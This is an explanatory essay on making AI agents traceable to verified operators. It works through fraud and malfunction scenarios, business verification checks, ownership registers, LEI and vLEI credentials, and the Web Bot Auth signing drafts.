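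A correctly matched certificate can still be wrong. Chan and colleagues' infrastructure paper gives the example of TRUSTe, later TrustArc, which certified websites' privacy policies and often did no checking. It cites 2009 research by Benjamin Edelman, who found that sites with the certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without one. A verified operator's name and a correct instance number would not have helped anyone who relied on that certificate.

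Investigating scam calls requires the most information. In the example of the scammer whose agent sets up calling agents with several deployers, the telephone company stores each calling agent's ID with its record of the call. When victims complain, the police use those records to identify the deployers, get a warrant for the deployers' logs if necessary, and follow the links between the agents back to the one that set them up and its user.

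Without instance numbers or links, the police would still learn which operators to approach, and each operator could search its logs for a call to a particular number at a particular time. But the police would have no reason to connect a call from one operator's agent with a call from another's, so they might open five investigations into one scammer. The operators' records could still link the cases if he had paid for every account with the same card. Chan and colleagues also claim only a modest gain from the IDs. The police could ask internet service providers to trace the sub-agents' network addresses, if the telephone company had recorded them, so at a conservative estimate the IDs would save time without letting the police do anything they couldn't already do.

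Measurement requires less detail about each agent but more care in counting. The visibility paper suggests that statistics drawn from identifiers could show governments and the public how much agents operate in high-risk settings. If Ana's assistant writes to twelve removal firms and each firm reports one message from one agent, a statistics office that adds up the reports will count twelve agents instead of one. Operators' names would let the office count traffic and see which companies produce it. To count agents, it would need either instance numbers that stay the same across firms or totals from the operators.

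Totals are the better choice, because the office doesn't need to know what any one agent did. Chan and colleagues point to differential privacy, which adds a controlled amount of random error so that a published total reveals very little about any one record. Harbour Desk could then report roughly how many of its instances dealt with banks or landlords last month. The office would have to trust the figures, though, and an operator might want to appear smaller than it is. The office could check the figures against the services' own traffic counts.

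An operator's name is least useful for the last goal. In a Sybil attack, one person creates many false identities to undermine a system that assumes each identity is a different person. The infrastructure paper gives a real example from music streaming, where one individual took millions of dollars from Spotify by artificially generating songs and streaming them from multiple fake accounts. If agents had run those accounts, the operator's name would have helped Spotify notice that many listeners used the same assistant. It would not have shown whether they were thousands of subscribers with similar habits or one subscriber with thousands of accounts.

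Instance numbers do not help much here either, because an honest user also has many instances. To spot duplicate users, the operator has to know more about them than an email address usually reveals. Even an operator that checked every user's passport could not see their accounts elsewhere. A better fit is a credential that proves a real person is behind an account without revealing who. Chan and colleagues mention revealing only that a real person is responsible for an agent as one way to limit what identity binding discloses. To stop duplicates, the credential would also have to prevent one person from using it twice at the same service. This protects the user's name better than a passport check does, but it is still a check on users, and the operator proposal doesn't include one.

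### A flooded booking form

The difference between naming an operator and numbering its instances is clearest when something goes wrong at one small business. Suppose a Harbour Desk instance requests a van through the removal firm's online form. The form accepts the request, but the confirmation page fails to load, so the instance treats the booking as failed and resubmits the form every four seconds for ten hours, sending 9,000 requests. On the same day, 60 other Harbour Desk subscribers each send one genuine request. These numbers are invented, and the three papers offer no measurements to replace them.

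If the requests carry only Harbour Desk's name, the firm's quickest defence is to refuse everything from Harbour Desk. This stops the flood but also turns away 60 people who wanted to hire a van. If the firm forgets to lift the block for a week and demand stays the same, it loses 420 enquiries. Ana's might be one of them, although neither she nor her assistant did anything wrong.

Suppose that each request also carries an instance number, a random string that means nothing to the firm. The firm's website could accept at most five requests a day from each instance. Five copies of the faulty request would get through along with the 60 genuine ones, so the firm would have 65 requests to read instead of 9,060. It would not have to wait for Harbour Desk to reply, and it would not learn whose assistant had malfunctioned.

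Blocking the network address the requests come from would work less well. Chan and colleagues note that different internet users can share an address, so the block might also shut out people who have no connection to Harbour Desk.

The number is less essential if the operator is competent. The firm could email Harbour Desk the address of the form and the times of the requests, and Harbour Desk should easily find the copy that sent 9,000 of them. This is why the table lists the operator's name as usually enough to stop a malfunction. But the firm would be relying on Harbour Desk to read the email that day and to have kept its logs. A number helps more when the bad request is harder to spot, such as a single threatening message among thousands that one operator's agents left on a forum. If the operator has deleted its logs, the number can still be used for blocking but can no longer be traced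 to an account.

Instance numbers offer much less protection against a subscriber who floods the form on purpose. He can start a new instance for every request, so the firm sees 9,000 numbers once each and its limit of five stops none of them. This takes little effort, since even regenerating a response creates a new instance. Linking old and new IDs would not stop him because, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge, a user could avoid the link by copying his earlier text into a new session.

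The firm could respond by accepting only 100 requests a day from Harbour Desk. If the 60 genuine requests were evenly mixed with the bogus ones, on average fewer than one of them would be accepted. The limit would protect the firm's staff but do almost nothing for its customers. Only Harbour Desk can see that all 9,000 requests came from one account, and closing that account is the only remedy that doesn't affect anyone else. Harbour Desk could also give the firm a number for each account that stayed the same across all its instances, though this would somewhat reduce the privacy of honest subscribers.

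The threat of blocking a whole operator is still useful. Harbour Desk's subscribers would complain if removal firms stopped accepting its bookings, so it has a reason to fix faults quickly. The threat is strongest against small operators. A firm that gets a third of its work through one very popular assistant can hardly afford to block it, and doing so would shut out far more innocent customers. Instance numbers are therefore most useful with the largest operators, which can also most easily afford to issue them.

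### One project, four operators

The hardest case for the proposal is when every identifier works as intended. Suppose a fraudster wants to sell retired teachers a pension scheme that does not exist. He asks Harbour Desk's assistant to list teachers' associations and their public contact details. An agent from a second operator drafts a friendly letter about retirement income, one from a third builds a website for a small financial firm, and one from a fourth phones people who reply and books appointments. All four operators have passed their business checks, and all four agents give their operator's true name and an instance number. Each request looks like ordinary work for a small business.

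Unlike in the scam-call scenario, the fraudster here carries the work from one agent to the next himself. No agent created another, so the police have no links to follow. The papers discuss related problems but don't solve this one. In the infrastructure paper, Chan and colleagues consider only a harmful task that an agent splits among its own sub-agents, which linked IDs could trace. They cite *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, a 2024 paper by Erik Jones, Anca Dragan and Jacob Steinhardt whose title describes the general danger. In the visibility paper, Chan and colleagues note that when a user combines systems from different deployers, each system might be too insignificant on its own to justify special measures.

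Revealing more to the counterparties would not have prevented the fraud. Even if every agent had shown the fraudster's real name, each counterparty would still have seen only a letter, a website or a telephone call. The case therefore doesn't show that counterparties should learn users' names. But it undermines a central assumption of the operator proposal, that the operator sees enough to make up for what the counterparty doesn't know, because each operator here has complete records of only harmless activity.

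The proposal works better after the harm has happened, because the victim may have evidence from several companies. A retired teacher who has lost money may have the letter, the address of the website and a record of the call. If each one leads to a verified operator, the police can approach up to three companies and compare the payment details on the accounts. Harbour Desk's part would be harder to find, because the victim never received anything from its assistant. A careful fraudster would also have used different details with each company.

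One reply is that operators should share information. The easiest version is a common list of customers caught misusing an agent. This would stop a fraudster from moving to a new company after another had closed his account, but it would not have stopped the fraudster here, because no operator had anything to report.

To catch a customer who splits a harmful project among several operators before he does harm, the operators would have to pool records of what their customers were doing and look for combinations that suggest fraud. This would probably fail, even with a good detector. Suppose, using invented figures, that the operators have ten million customers between them, that 100 of these are splitting up harmful projects, and that the detector catches 90 percent of the 100 and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. It would flag 90 guilty customers and about 100,000 innocent ones, so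 fewer than one flagged customer in a thousand would have done anything wrong. The operators would also have had to show competitors what all ten million customers were working on. The detector would have to be far more accurate than this for its warnings to be useful.

Finance offers a more promising model. The visibility paper mentions that the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates US futures markets, collects identifying information about traders above a certain size so that it can combine their data across accounts and brokers. This avoids two of the difficulties, because brokers do not have to show one another their customers' business and small traders are left out. Trades can also be added up, whereas a letter about pensions and a website cannot. A regulator could similarly add up the calls that one person's agents make through several operators, or the accounts they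 open, and might catch someone who spread 50,000 automated calls over ten companies. It would miss the pension fraud, which needed only a few dozen.

Combining records in this way also requires the operators to know that their customers are the same person. A trusted intermediary, like the one Chan and colleagues suggest for holding identity information, could match customers without telling the operators who else those customers deal with. But it could match only the information the operators had collected, and customers can easily defeat matching by email address. For matching to work, Harbour Desk would have to verify the identity of Ana and all its other customers. The removal firm still would not learn her name, but the proposal's promise to leave end users alone would cover much less than it first seemed to.

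Searching for similarities within one operator's records is easier. Chan and colleagues suggest that a deployer could compare user inputs across instances to find links that a user has tried to hide, though they think such an invasive measure may suit only high-stakes uses. This comparison would catch a fraudster who used four Harbour Desk sessions, but he could avoid it by opening accounts with three other companies.

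The most practical reply is to put the stronger checks where a harmless-looking project has to do something consequential. Chan and colleagues suggest prioritizing tools for potentially high-risk activities, such as scientific platforms that handle pathogens or dangerous chemicals. This would work however many operators a person had used. A laboratory supplier does not need to know who drafted an order if it can establish who is ordering and what for. Similarly, a telephone company could ask who is responsible before letting an agent make thousands of calls. Applied this way, the papers' suggestion about high-stakes settings would require the user's identity for a few actions and only the operator's name for most.

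Such checks cannot cover every tool a fraudster might use, and they should not, because most letters and websites are legitimate. In the pension case, the fraudster might not face a serious check until a teacher sent him money. The bank receiving the money would then probably know more about him than all four operators did.

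## What a business verification check proves

Before Harbour Desk's name can go on its assistant's messages, someone has to confirm that Harbour Desk is a real company. Regulated finance already works this way. Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, points out that a software agent cannot become a counterparty there on its own, because an institution must first open an account for the customer behind it and screen that customer for money laundering. In decentralized finance, where people trade through programs on a blockchain, software can control a wallet without anyone opening an account for it. Email is closer to decentralized finance, because the removal firm's mail server accepts a message from Harbour Desk's assistant whether or not the company exists.

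A know-your-business check would close that gap, but only for the questions that documents can answer.

### From register entry to renewal

The checker might be a bank, a marketplace or a specialist vendor. It usually starts with the company register, the official list of companies formed under a state's law. The entry shows that Harbour Desk Ltd exists, when it was formed, where it accepts official letters and, in many countries, who its directors are. The removal firm would know whom to sue, but not whether the company has staff, customers or money. The address may belong to a formation agent, a business that sets up companies for other people and receives their post, and the directors may do nothing except sign documents.

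Findley, Nielson and Sharman's *Global Shell Games* describes a New Zealand case of this kind. A court convicted Lu Zhang, who was on paper a director of companies that the GT Group had formed, on 74 counts of giving a false address. It soon released her because she knew nothing of any other crimes. The rest of what the GT Group did was legal in New Zealand, although criminals had used its shell companies to launder money for Mexico's Sinaloa drug cartel.

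The registration number prevents mix-ups, since there may be a Harbour Desk Ltd in England and a Harbour Desk LLC in Delaware, and a company that changes its name normally keeps its number. The number is unique only within its register, so the checker has to record which register it came from. The number is also public and anyone can copy it onto a website, so a correct number doesn't establish that the website, or the agent, belongs to that company.

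The check then turns to the beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control the company. Many laws count anyone who holds 25 percent or more, plus anyone who controls the company by other means. Layers of companies make these people harder to identify. Suppose a woman owns 60 percent of a holding company, which owns 40 percent of Harbour Desk. Multiplying the two stakes gives her 24 percent, just under the threshold, but she controls the holding company and so decides how it votes its whole 40 percent. Whether she is counted depends on whether the checker multiplies stakes or follows control.

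A business verification check may rely on what the company itself declared. Findley, Gullo and colleagues (2022) found in *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* that Britain's company register, which required no proof at the time, listed a Mr Jesus Christ whose country of residence was "Heaven". Since November 2025 Britain has been phasing in identity checks for directors and controlling owners. These should remove invented people, but a real person can still hold shares on someone else's instructions.

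The checker then has to establish that the applicant may act for the company. If Harbour Desk's finance manager fills in the form, the checker can ask a listed director to confirm her authority or ask for a signed board resolution. Without this step, a stranger could attach Harbour Desk's verification to their own agent. But the manager's authority to apply for an identifier doesn't determine what the assistant may do with it, and she may lose that authority, for example by leaving the company.

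Sanctions screening compares the names of the company, its directors and its owners with government lists of people and organizations that others may not do business with. It depends heavily on the ownership step because US sanctions, for example, also cover a company if listed people together own half of it or more, even when the company itself is not listed. A clear result means only that no name matched on the day of the check. Most fraudsters have never been on a sanctions list, and a company formed last week is very unlikely to be on one.

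Renewal repeats some or all of these steps later, because every answer can go out of date.

### A shell that passes

The pension fraudster from the earlier example was a customer of four operators and used their agents. He could instead form a company, Brindle Retirement Ltd, and run an agent of his own. Brindle is on the register and its number is correct. He owns all the shares and proves who he is with his own passport. As the only director, he has authority to apply. He has no criminal record and is on no sanctions list. Renewal is due in a year, and he plans to finish the fraud in three months.

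Every answer he gives is true, so a more careful check of the same documents would not stop him. The check would still help the police, who would have his name, passport details and probably an address. That should deter anyone who expects the victims to complain while the police can still reach him.

He can weaken this protection by paying a student to hold the shares and serve as director. The student's passport is genuine too. The ownership declaration is now wrong because the fraudster is the real beneficial owner, but nothing in the file shows this. When the police trace Brindle through its verified name, they find the student, who may know as little as Lu Zhang did.

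A checker could ask for evidence that is harder to produce quickly, such as filed accounts, tax records, a lease or two years of bank statements. Brindle would probably fail, but so would Harbour Desk in its first month, because an honest start-up has no more history than a shell company.

### What happened when researchers asked for anonymous companies

The best evidence on whether businesses carry out such checks comes from an experiment on formation firms, which sell companies. Findley, Nielson and Sharman ran its first round around 2010 and 2011, and Findley and colleagues report it alongside a second round from 2020 and 2021. The Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, requires countries to make sure that companies can be traced to their real owners. The experiment tested whether formation firms apply this rule when they don't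 know anyone is watching.

The researchers searched Google for such firms in every country and found 3,773, of which 1,785 were in the United States. They wrote to the firms as 21 invented consultants, whose supposed home countries ranged from Northern Europe to West Africa. Each consultant wanted a company that would limit his liability, reduce his taxes and keep his affairs confidential, and asked what it would cost and which identity documents he would need. The researchers approached each firm twice, at least three months apart. They randomly varied the customer's nationality and what he disclosed about himself to compare how firms treated low-risk and high-risk customers.

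Of the 7,146 approaches, 4,365 got no reply and 747 were refused. In 1,418 cases the firm asked for photo identification, with or without a certified copy. In the remaining 616, the firm was willing to form the company without identification. Those 616 were 22 percent of the replies and a little under 9 percent of all approaches.

Firms in wealthy countries were worse at asking for identification than those in offshore centres. A customer would have needed to approach more than 25 offshore firms to find one willing to go ahead without identification, compared with about 10 in the countries of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. American firms rarely answered, but 274 of the 660 that did were willing to go ahead without identification.

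The firms also treated suspicious customers much as they treated ordinary ones. However, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2014) report in *Results from the First International Field Experiment on Corporate Transparency* that firms complied less when the customer offered to pay a premium.

Some firms that made offers by email might still have asked for a passport before handing over the company. Even if a formation firm never asks for identification, a later checker can ask the owners for it directly. The results matter most for a checker who takes the formation papers at face value, because the firm that prepared them may never have asked who the customer was.

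Stricter laws did not clearly improve compliance. In the second round, with about 5,400 approaches, 10 percent produced an offer without identification, and the share that led a firm to ask for certified identification fell from 9.7 to 5.6 percent. The researchers had a larger and different set of firms to contact by then, so this does not establish a decline, but it makes an improvement after a decade of new rules hard to believe. Findley and colleagues also scored the laws of 61 jurisdictions and compared the 2010 scores with how firms behaved in the first round. Places with stricter laws had more compliant firms, but the scores accounted for only about a sixth of the variation in compliance. Among major jurisdictions, practice fell furthest short of the law in the United States.

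### Ownership registers

If the firms that sell companies don't reliably ask who is buying, a government can collect the owners' names itself. In the Corporate Transparency Act of 2021, the US Congress required companies to report their owners to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury, with an image of each owner's identity document. The requirement took effect in 2024 and covered nearly 33 million companies, which had filed about 15 million reports before the government narrowed it, according to CBS News' *Musk said he'd "look into" a corporate disclosure law*.

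U.S. beneficial ownership reporting now covers very few companies. An interim rule of March 2025 exempted companies formed in the United States, and a final rule of August 2026 made the exemption permanent. Foreign companies registered to do business in the country must still report their foreign owners, but not their American ones, according to U.S. Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026). In a lawsuit, 20 states and the District of Columbia put the number of companies still covered at under 30,000, according to Land Line's *BOI reporting*. The states also argue that a foreign company can avoid reporting by setting up an American subsidiary.

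FinCEN plans to delete its existing reports on exempt companies by February 2027, according to National Law Review's *States Challenge FinCEN's Corporate Transparency Act Exemptions*. The states sued in October 2026 to stop it, and two county prosecutors filed their own suit in November.

The prosecutors and the Treasury disagree about whether it is worth collecting identities before anyone has done wrong, a question that also matters for AI operators. As CBS News reports, the prosecutors argue that investigators cannot know in advance which companies they will need to look at, so the records are useful only if someone has already collected them. Without them, an investigator has to subpoena one bank after another. The Treasury answers that indiscriminate collection yields little of high value and costs law-abiding small businesses billions of dollars a year.

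The prosecutors' argument fits AI operators better than companies in general. A corner shop's customers can go back to the shop, but the removal firm may have only an email from a company it has never met. The Treasury's argument about cost applies to both.

The end of federal ownership reporting for U.S. companies has little practical effect on a KYB checker, because the federal database was never open to the public. Jean-Newman (2026) notes in *FinCEN Permanently Ends BOI Reporting for U.S. Companies* that banks and a handful of states still ask American companies about their owners. But an outside checker has little to compare the answers with. Delaware's register, for example, doesn't list the owners of a limited liability company. European registers hold more, although in November 2022 the EU's Court of Justice struck down the rule that opened them to any member of the public.

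### One legal duty to check

The EU already requires some private companies to verify businesses they deal with. Article 30 of the Digital Services Act applies to online marketplaces, meaning platforms on which consumers can buy from traders, unless the marketplace is itself a small business. Before a trader can offer anything to consumers in the EU, the marketplace must obtain:

- the trader's name, address, telephone number and email address
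- a copy of an identity document, or an electronic identification
- payment account details
- the trade register and registration number, if the trader has one
- a signed commitment to offer only products and services that comply with EU law

The marketplace must then make "best efforts" to assess whether the information is reliable and complete, using free official databases or documents it requests from the trader. The trader is liable for the accuracy of the information. If the marketplace later has reason to think something is wrong or out of date, it must ask for a correction and suspend a trader who doesn't provide one.

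Article 30 divides the information much as the operator proposal would. Buyers see the contact details, the register entry and the commitment. The marketplace keeps the identity document and the payment details and discloses them only where the law requires. If Harbour Desk sold subscriptions through a large app store, the store would have to check it this way. The check would cover Harbour Desk as a seller, but not the emails its assistant sends to removal firms.

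The duty is lighter than a bank's because Article 30 doesn't require the marketplace to identify beneficial owners or screen for sanctions. Brindle would satisfy it with a real passport and a real bank account. The marketplace must also delete the information six months after its contract with the trader ends, which suits a dispute about a faulty product better than a pension fraud that a teacher discovers when she retires.

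### The Legal Entity Identifier and its signed form

Under Article 30, each marketplace does its own check, but many parties can rely on the single check behind a Legal Entity Identifier (LEI), a 20-character code for one organization. Financial regulators introduced the LEI after the 2008 crisis because they had struggled to work out which firms owed money to which. The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF), a non-profit, accredits the organizations that issue the codes. There were 40 accredited issuers in August 2026. An issuer validates the applicant's details and publishes them in an open database.

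An LEI therefore covers the first two steps of a business check well. It covers ownership less well, because the record can list a parent company but not the people who ultimately own the business.

The organization and the issuer are supposed to review the record at least once a year, but many organizations don't. GLEIF's *Global LEI Data Quality Report* (2026) counts 3,416,672 records in August 2026, of which 1,195,418 (35 percent) had lapsed. The same report gives the database an average quality score of 99.99, which is possible because a record can pass the checks on its format and consistency even if nobody at the company has looked at it for three years.

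A lapsed LEI still identifies the right company. Stephan Wolf, then GLEIF's chief executive, said in WatersTechnology's *Lapsed LEIs* that a code remains valid after its renewal date. But a lapse removes the assurance that the company's name, address and parent are still the same.

Whether companies renew seems to depend mostly on whether they face consequences for not renewing. LEI Worldwide, which sells legal entity identifiers (LEIs), calculates from GLEIF's April 2026 figures that 60 percent of the LEIs of American operating organizations had lapsed, compared with 15 percent in India. It attributes India's lower rate to the Reserve Bank of India, which ties the LEI to a company's banking obligations.

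An LEI is public, so quoting one proves nothing about who is quoting it. To address this, GLEIF created the verifiable LEI (vLEI), a set of digitally signed credentials that connect an organization's code to the people who act for it. Authority passes down in stages, starting when GLEIF authorizes an issuer. GLEIF's *Qualified vLEI Issuer Identifier Governance Framework and vLEI Credential Framework* (2026) requires at least two of the issuer's representatives to prove their identities in a live session, typically a video call without filters or avatars. GLEIF's representative compares each person with their identity document, then sends a challenge unique to that session. Each person signs the challenge with a private key, which only they should hold, to show that they control the credential they are about to receive.

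The issuer then verifies the company and its designated representative. That representative appoints the people who will manage the company's credentials, and the company can have further credentials issued to people in official roles, such as chief executive, or functional roles, such as buyer. Anyone shown a credential can check each link back to GLEIF. The credential fails if GLEIF or an issuer has revoked an earlier credential in the chain. GLEIF revokes an issuer's credential if that issuer's LEI lapses, and the issuer's customers then have up to 90 days to move to another issuer.

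The last stage, from a person to an AI agent, is the least developed. *Why AI Agents Need Verifiable Organizational Identity* (Kech, 2026) describes Agent-Anchor, a hackathon entry that gives a company's agents vLEI identities so that a customer can check during a call which company an agent represents. Kech, the current chief executive of GLEIF, which runs the vLEI system, says Agent-Anchor is a prototype and not a deployed product.

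The vLEI adds most to the authority step. If Harbour Desk's finance manager leaves, the company can have her credential revoked, whereas a signed board resolution on file would still look valid. The vLEI doesn't show whether a company does real business, so Brindle's credentials could pass verification.

### Checking again, and what it costs

Suppose, for illustration, that 10 percent of operators go through a significant change each year, such as a new owner, a departed director or a closure. If nobody checks again, 27 percent of the records will be out of date after three years. With yearly checks, the figure never exceeds 10 percent and averages about 5. With monthly checks, it stays below 1 percent. The pattern holds for any steady rate of change, and most of the gain comes from moving from one check to regular ones.

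Continuing checks don't have to repeat the whole verification. Software can watch for changes to a register entry and compare names with new sanctions lists every day, so the checker only needs to contact the company when something changes. GLEIF also lets any user challenge a record. In August 2026 it closed 3,990 challenges in an average of five days each, and 2,750 of them led to an update. People could use a similar channel to report that an AI operator's complaints address no longer works.

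Checking documents more often would still miss Brindle, because its documents don't change during its three months of business. Complaints about its agent would be much better evidence, but they arrive only after somebody has lost money.

Verification costs a small operator more in proportion to its size. Suppose a yearly check costs 100 dollars in fees and three hours of work at 40 dollars an hour, or 220 dollars in total. That is about half a cent for each of Harbour Desk's 40,000 subscribers, but 11 dollars per client for a bookkeeper who runs an agent for 20 clients. The bookkeeper may never have formed a company, in which case much of the check would verify her as an individual.

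The same 220 dollars would not deter a fraudster who hopes to take 200,000. Findley and colleagues put the price of a shell company at a few hundred to a few thousand dollars, so Brindle might cost him 520 dollars, including the check. The check does make it expensive to use disposable names in bulk. A spammer who wanted 1,000 verified operators, so that he could replace each one when it was blocked, would pay about 520,000 dollars. He would also need many different owners, because a checker would soon notice the same passport behind hundreds of companies.

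This favours a light check for most operators. A register entry, a number, confirmation from a director and a working complaints address would make mass impersonation expensive without burdening the bookkeeper much. Checks on owners, evidence of trading and frequent re-checking make more sense for operators whose agents take payments or open accounts. At either level, an identifier should stop passing verification soon after its renewal date, with a few weeks' grace for a company that has forgotten to pay the fee. Otherwise operators will have as little reason to renew as the American companies whose LEIs have lapsed.

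## How an agent's action is tied to a verified operator

A business check can establish that Harbour Desk Ltd exists, but anyone can type its name into a web form. The removal firm needs evidence that a particular request came from the company that passed the check, and a digital signature provides part of it. Harbour Desk creates a pair of linked keys, keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. Only someone with the private key can produce a valid signature, which anyone can check with the public key.

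Harbour Desk's signature would be useful in a dispute between the two companies because the removal firm can't forge it. A shared password would be weaker evidence, because the removal firm could have used it to write the message itself.

*Signing HTTP Messages* (Backman, Richer and Sporny, 2020) described how to sign HTTP messages, the requests and replies that browsers and websites exchange. The signer chooses which parts of a message to sign, so the signature stays valid if a computer along the way changes other parts. This work became a standard, HTTP Message Signatures (RFC 9421), in February 2024.

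A website that receives a signature still has to find the right public key. In October 2025 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, set up a working group called Web Bot Auth to solve this for automated traffic. The group's charter, *Web Bot Auth*, covers agents that visit websites meant for people. It leaves out email and the interfaces that agents use to deal with each other, so neither Ana's original email nor her assistant's request to Tern Routing's agent would carry one of these signatures. An agent using the removal firm's online booking form could.

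### One signed request

Engineers at Cloudflare and Google wrote the group's main draft, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026). Under this draft, Harbour Desk puts its public key in a file called a key directory at a fixed place on its website. When Ana's assistant submits the booking form, Harbour Desk's software adds several fields to the request and signs them. The table shows a simplified version with invented values.

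| Part of the request | Value | Whom or what it identifies |
|---|---|---|
| Destination | The booking form at removals.example | The removal firm |
| Signature-Agent | harbourdesk.example | The operator, but only by its web domain |
| Key ID | A fingerprint of Harbour Desk's public key | The key, and through it the operator |
| Created and expires | 10:00:00 and 10:01:00 | Nobody |
| Nonce | A random string, used once | This one request |
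| Content digest | A fingerprint of the completed form | Nobody |
| Instance reference | 7f3c | The running copy of the assistant |
| Signature | A long string that the private key produces from the rows above | Whoever holds the private key |

No field identifies Ana, although the form itself will contain her telephone number. Meunier and Major forbid operators to tie a signing key to a particular person. Harbour Desk would have to choose to add the instance reference, since the draft lets an agent sign extra fields but doesn't define this one. Harbour Desk could instead give every instance its own key, but the directory would then grow very long, and Meunier and Major advise websites to reject directories with too many keys.

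The removal firm's website, or a company such as Cloudflare that filters traffic for it, then does the following:

1. It reads the domain and fetches Harbour Desk's key directory, unless it has a recent copy.
2. It finds the key that matches the fingerprint in the request.
3. It uses that key to check the signature.
4. It checks that the signature has not expired and, if it keeps a list, that the nonce is new.
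5. It looks up harbourdesk.example in a register of verified operators and finds Harbour Desk Ltd, its registration number and its complaints address.

The first four steps are part of Web Bot Auth. The operator proposal also needs the fifth, which the draft leaves to others.

A signature protects only the signed parts of a request. The draft requires an agent to sign only the receiving site's address and the field that names the operator's domain. Anyone who sees a request with only these parts signed can reuse its signature for any page and any content on the same site until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend an expiry of no more than 24 hours. For example, a dishonest employee at a company that handles the removal firm's traffic could copy the signature from Ana's request and attach it to fifty fake bookings that afternoon, all of which would appear to come from Harbour Desk.

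Signing the page and a fingerprint of the form's contents prevents this. Meunier and Major don't require the fingerprint because most automated traffic only reads pages, and calculating it would slow agents down. But an operator that is accountable for what its agents send should sign the contents of every submission.

A website can also guard against replayed requests by refusing any that reuse a nonce. However, in *Hosted Key Directories for Web Bot Auth*, Singh (2026) reported in July that none of the checking software he had observed did this. His own signing software limits replays by making signatures expire after 60 seconds.

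Websites can also attribute a valid signature to the wrong company. At a working group meeting in November 2025, Jonathan Hoyland objected that anyone can publish someone else's public key at their own address (IETF, 2025). The copier can't sign anything with that key, but careless checking makes a more serious fraud possible. Suppose a fraudster publishes his own key, the removal firm's software saves it, and he then signs a request that claims to come from harbourdesk.example. If the software saved the key without recording where it came from, it would accept the request as Harbour Desk's. Harbour Desk could not detect this, because the software would never fetch its directory. Meunier and Major therefore require websites to check the key and the address as a pair.

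### A domain is not a company

If every check succeeds, the removal firm knows that whoever controls harbourdesk.example endorsed the key that signed the request. Meunier and Major write that a valid signature "says nothing about who operates the Agent". It also doesn't show that the agent is harmless or that it has permission to make the request.

Verifying a domain is therefore much weaker than verifying a company. A fraudster could register harbour-desk.example, with a hyphen, in a few minutes and publish a key there. His signatures would be valid and would correctly identify his domain, but a busy person at the removal firm might not notice the hyphen. He could also abandon the domain after the first complaints and register another. Meunier and Major do not try to prevent this, because they designed the protocol for honest operators who want websites to recognize them from one visit to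 the next.

*Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026) would let operators publish more about themselves on a card, including a name, contact addresses that would help anyone who wanted to complain, the agent's purpose and how many requests to expect from it. The card could also state whether a user set off the request, so the removal firm would know that a customer was waiting, but not who. But operators write their own cards, and almost every field is optional. The draft defines no field for a company registration number, and Guerreiro and colleagues warn that malicious operators may list details that belong to others.

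Singh's proposal comes closer to the fifth step. A registry would publish keys for many operators and would have to explain how it checked them. It might offer three levels of assurance. At the lowest, the operator proves only that it holds the private key; at the next, it also proves that it controls a domain; and at the highest, the registry verifies its legal identity. To enroll Harbour Desk at the highest level, the registry would send it a random challenge to sign with its key and run a KYB check, perhaps using a vLEI. A website that trusted the registry could then trace a signature to a verified company.

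The registry would have to repeat both parts of the check. Harbour Desk could remain a sound company but forget to renew its domain, and a stranger who bought the domain could publish a new key there. If the register still linked the domain to Harbour Desk Ltd, the stranger would inherit its verified status.

Singh's main concern is small operators. The bookkeeper with 20 clients may have no website on which to publish a key, and websites that accept only signed agents would treat hers as an anonymous bot. A registry could publish her public key while she kept the private one, so the registry could not sign in her name. Singh suggests that it could also list her under a pseudonym and hold her verified details itself. This would address the concern of He and colleagues about the privacy of small enterprises. (Singh runs software of this kind and so has an interest in the idea.)

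Each operator should have its own address within the registry. Singh reports that at least one widely used checking program treats all the keys in a directory as belonging to one agent. If the registry put all operators in a single directory, one operator's spam could get others blocked. A similar problem arises when a hosting platform signs for all its customers, because the signature identifies the platform rather than the business that wrote the agent's instructions.

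### Withdrawing a key

Web Bot Auth has no way to cancel a key immediately. If a thief copies Harbour Desk's private key, the company can delete the matching public key from its directory, but websites will keep accepting the thief's signatures until their saved copies of the directory expire. The sample directory in Meunier and Major's draft lets websites keep a copy for a day, so a stolen key could work for up to a day after the company deletes it. Singh's software sets copies to expire after five minutes.

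If a website can't reach an operator's directory, it should not assume that the operator has deleted its keys. Otherwise, a short fault on Harbour Desk's website could shut out all 40,000 subscribers. Meunier and Major tell websites to keep using the saved copy when the directory is unreachable.

Withdrawing an operator's verified status does not delete its key. If Harbour Desk's business check lapses, its signatures remain valid, so a website also has to check the register to find out that the operator is no longer verified. Guerreiro and colleagues suggest that a registry could notify websites when it removes an entry, so that they don't have to wait for their next routine check.

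### Showing that the operator acts for a customer

Harbour Desk's signature shows that its key signed the booking, but not that any customer asked for one. Meunier and Major leave this kind of permission, known as delegation, to other standards, but they do allow more than one company to sign a request. In their example, Alice's agent uses a browser run by another company, and the browser's signature also covers the agent's. This shows that the browser forwarded a request carrying the agent's signature, but not that Alice's agent had authorized the browser to act for it.

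Two signatures would still help with resellers such as Homeward, because the removal firm would learn which companies had handled the request. It would not learn which of them had agreed to be accountable for it.

To show permission, one party can sign a credential that gives another limited authority. A credential for Ana's booking might contain:

- Agent: the holder of Harbour Desk's signing key
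- Customer: reference 8841
- Permission: book one van for a date between 1 and 7 March
- Limit: 600 dollars
- Valid until: 20 February

The removal firm would check the signature on the credential, then confirm that the request came from the holder of the key named in it, because otherwise anyone with a copy could use it. It would also check that the booking fits the limits and that nobody has cancelled the permission. If an attacker hijacked the assistant and tried to book forty vans, the firm could refuse all but one without consulting Harbour Desk. The firm would see a customer reference instead of Ana's name, but it could link her bookings if the reference never changed.

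How much this proves depends on who signs the credential. If Harbour Desk signs it, the removal firm has only Harbour Desk's word that the customer exists and agreed. Ana could sign it herself with a key on her phone that has no name attached, but the firm couldn't distinguish her key from one that Harbour Desk had invented. A third party that knows Ana, such as her bank, could vouch that the key belongs to a real customer. The firm still wouldn't learn her name, but the bank might learn that she was using the assistant. Stronger evidence of a customer's consent therefore usually requires someone besides the operator to know something about the customer.

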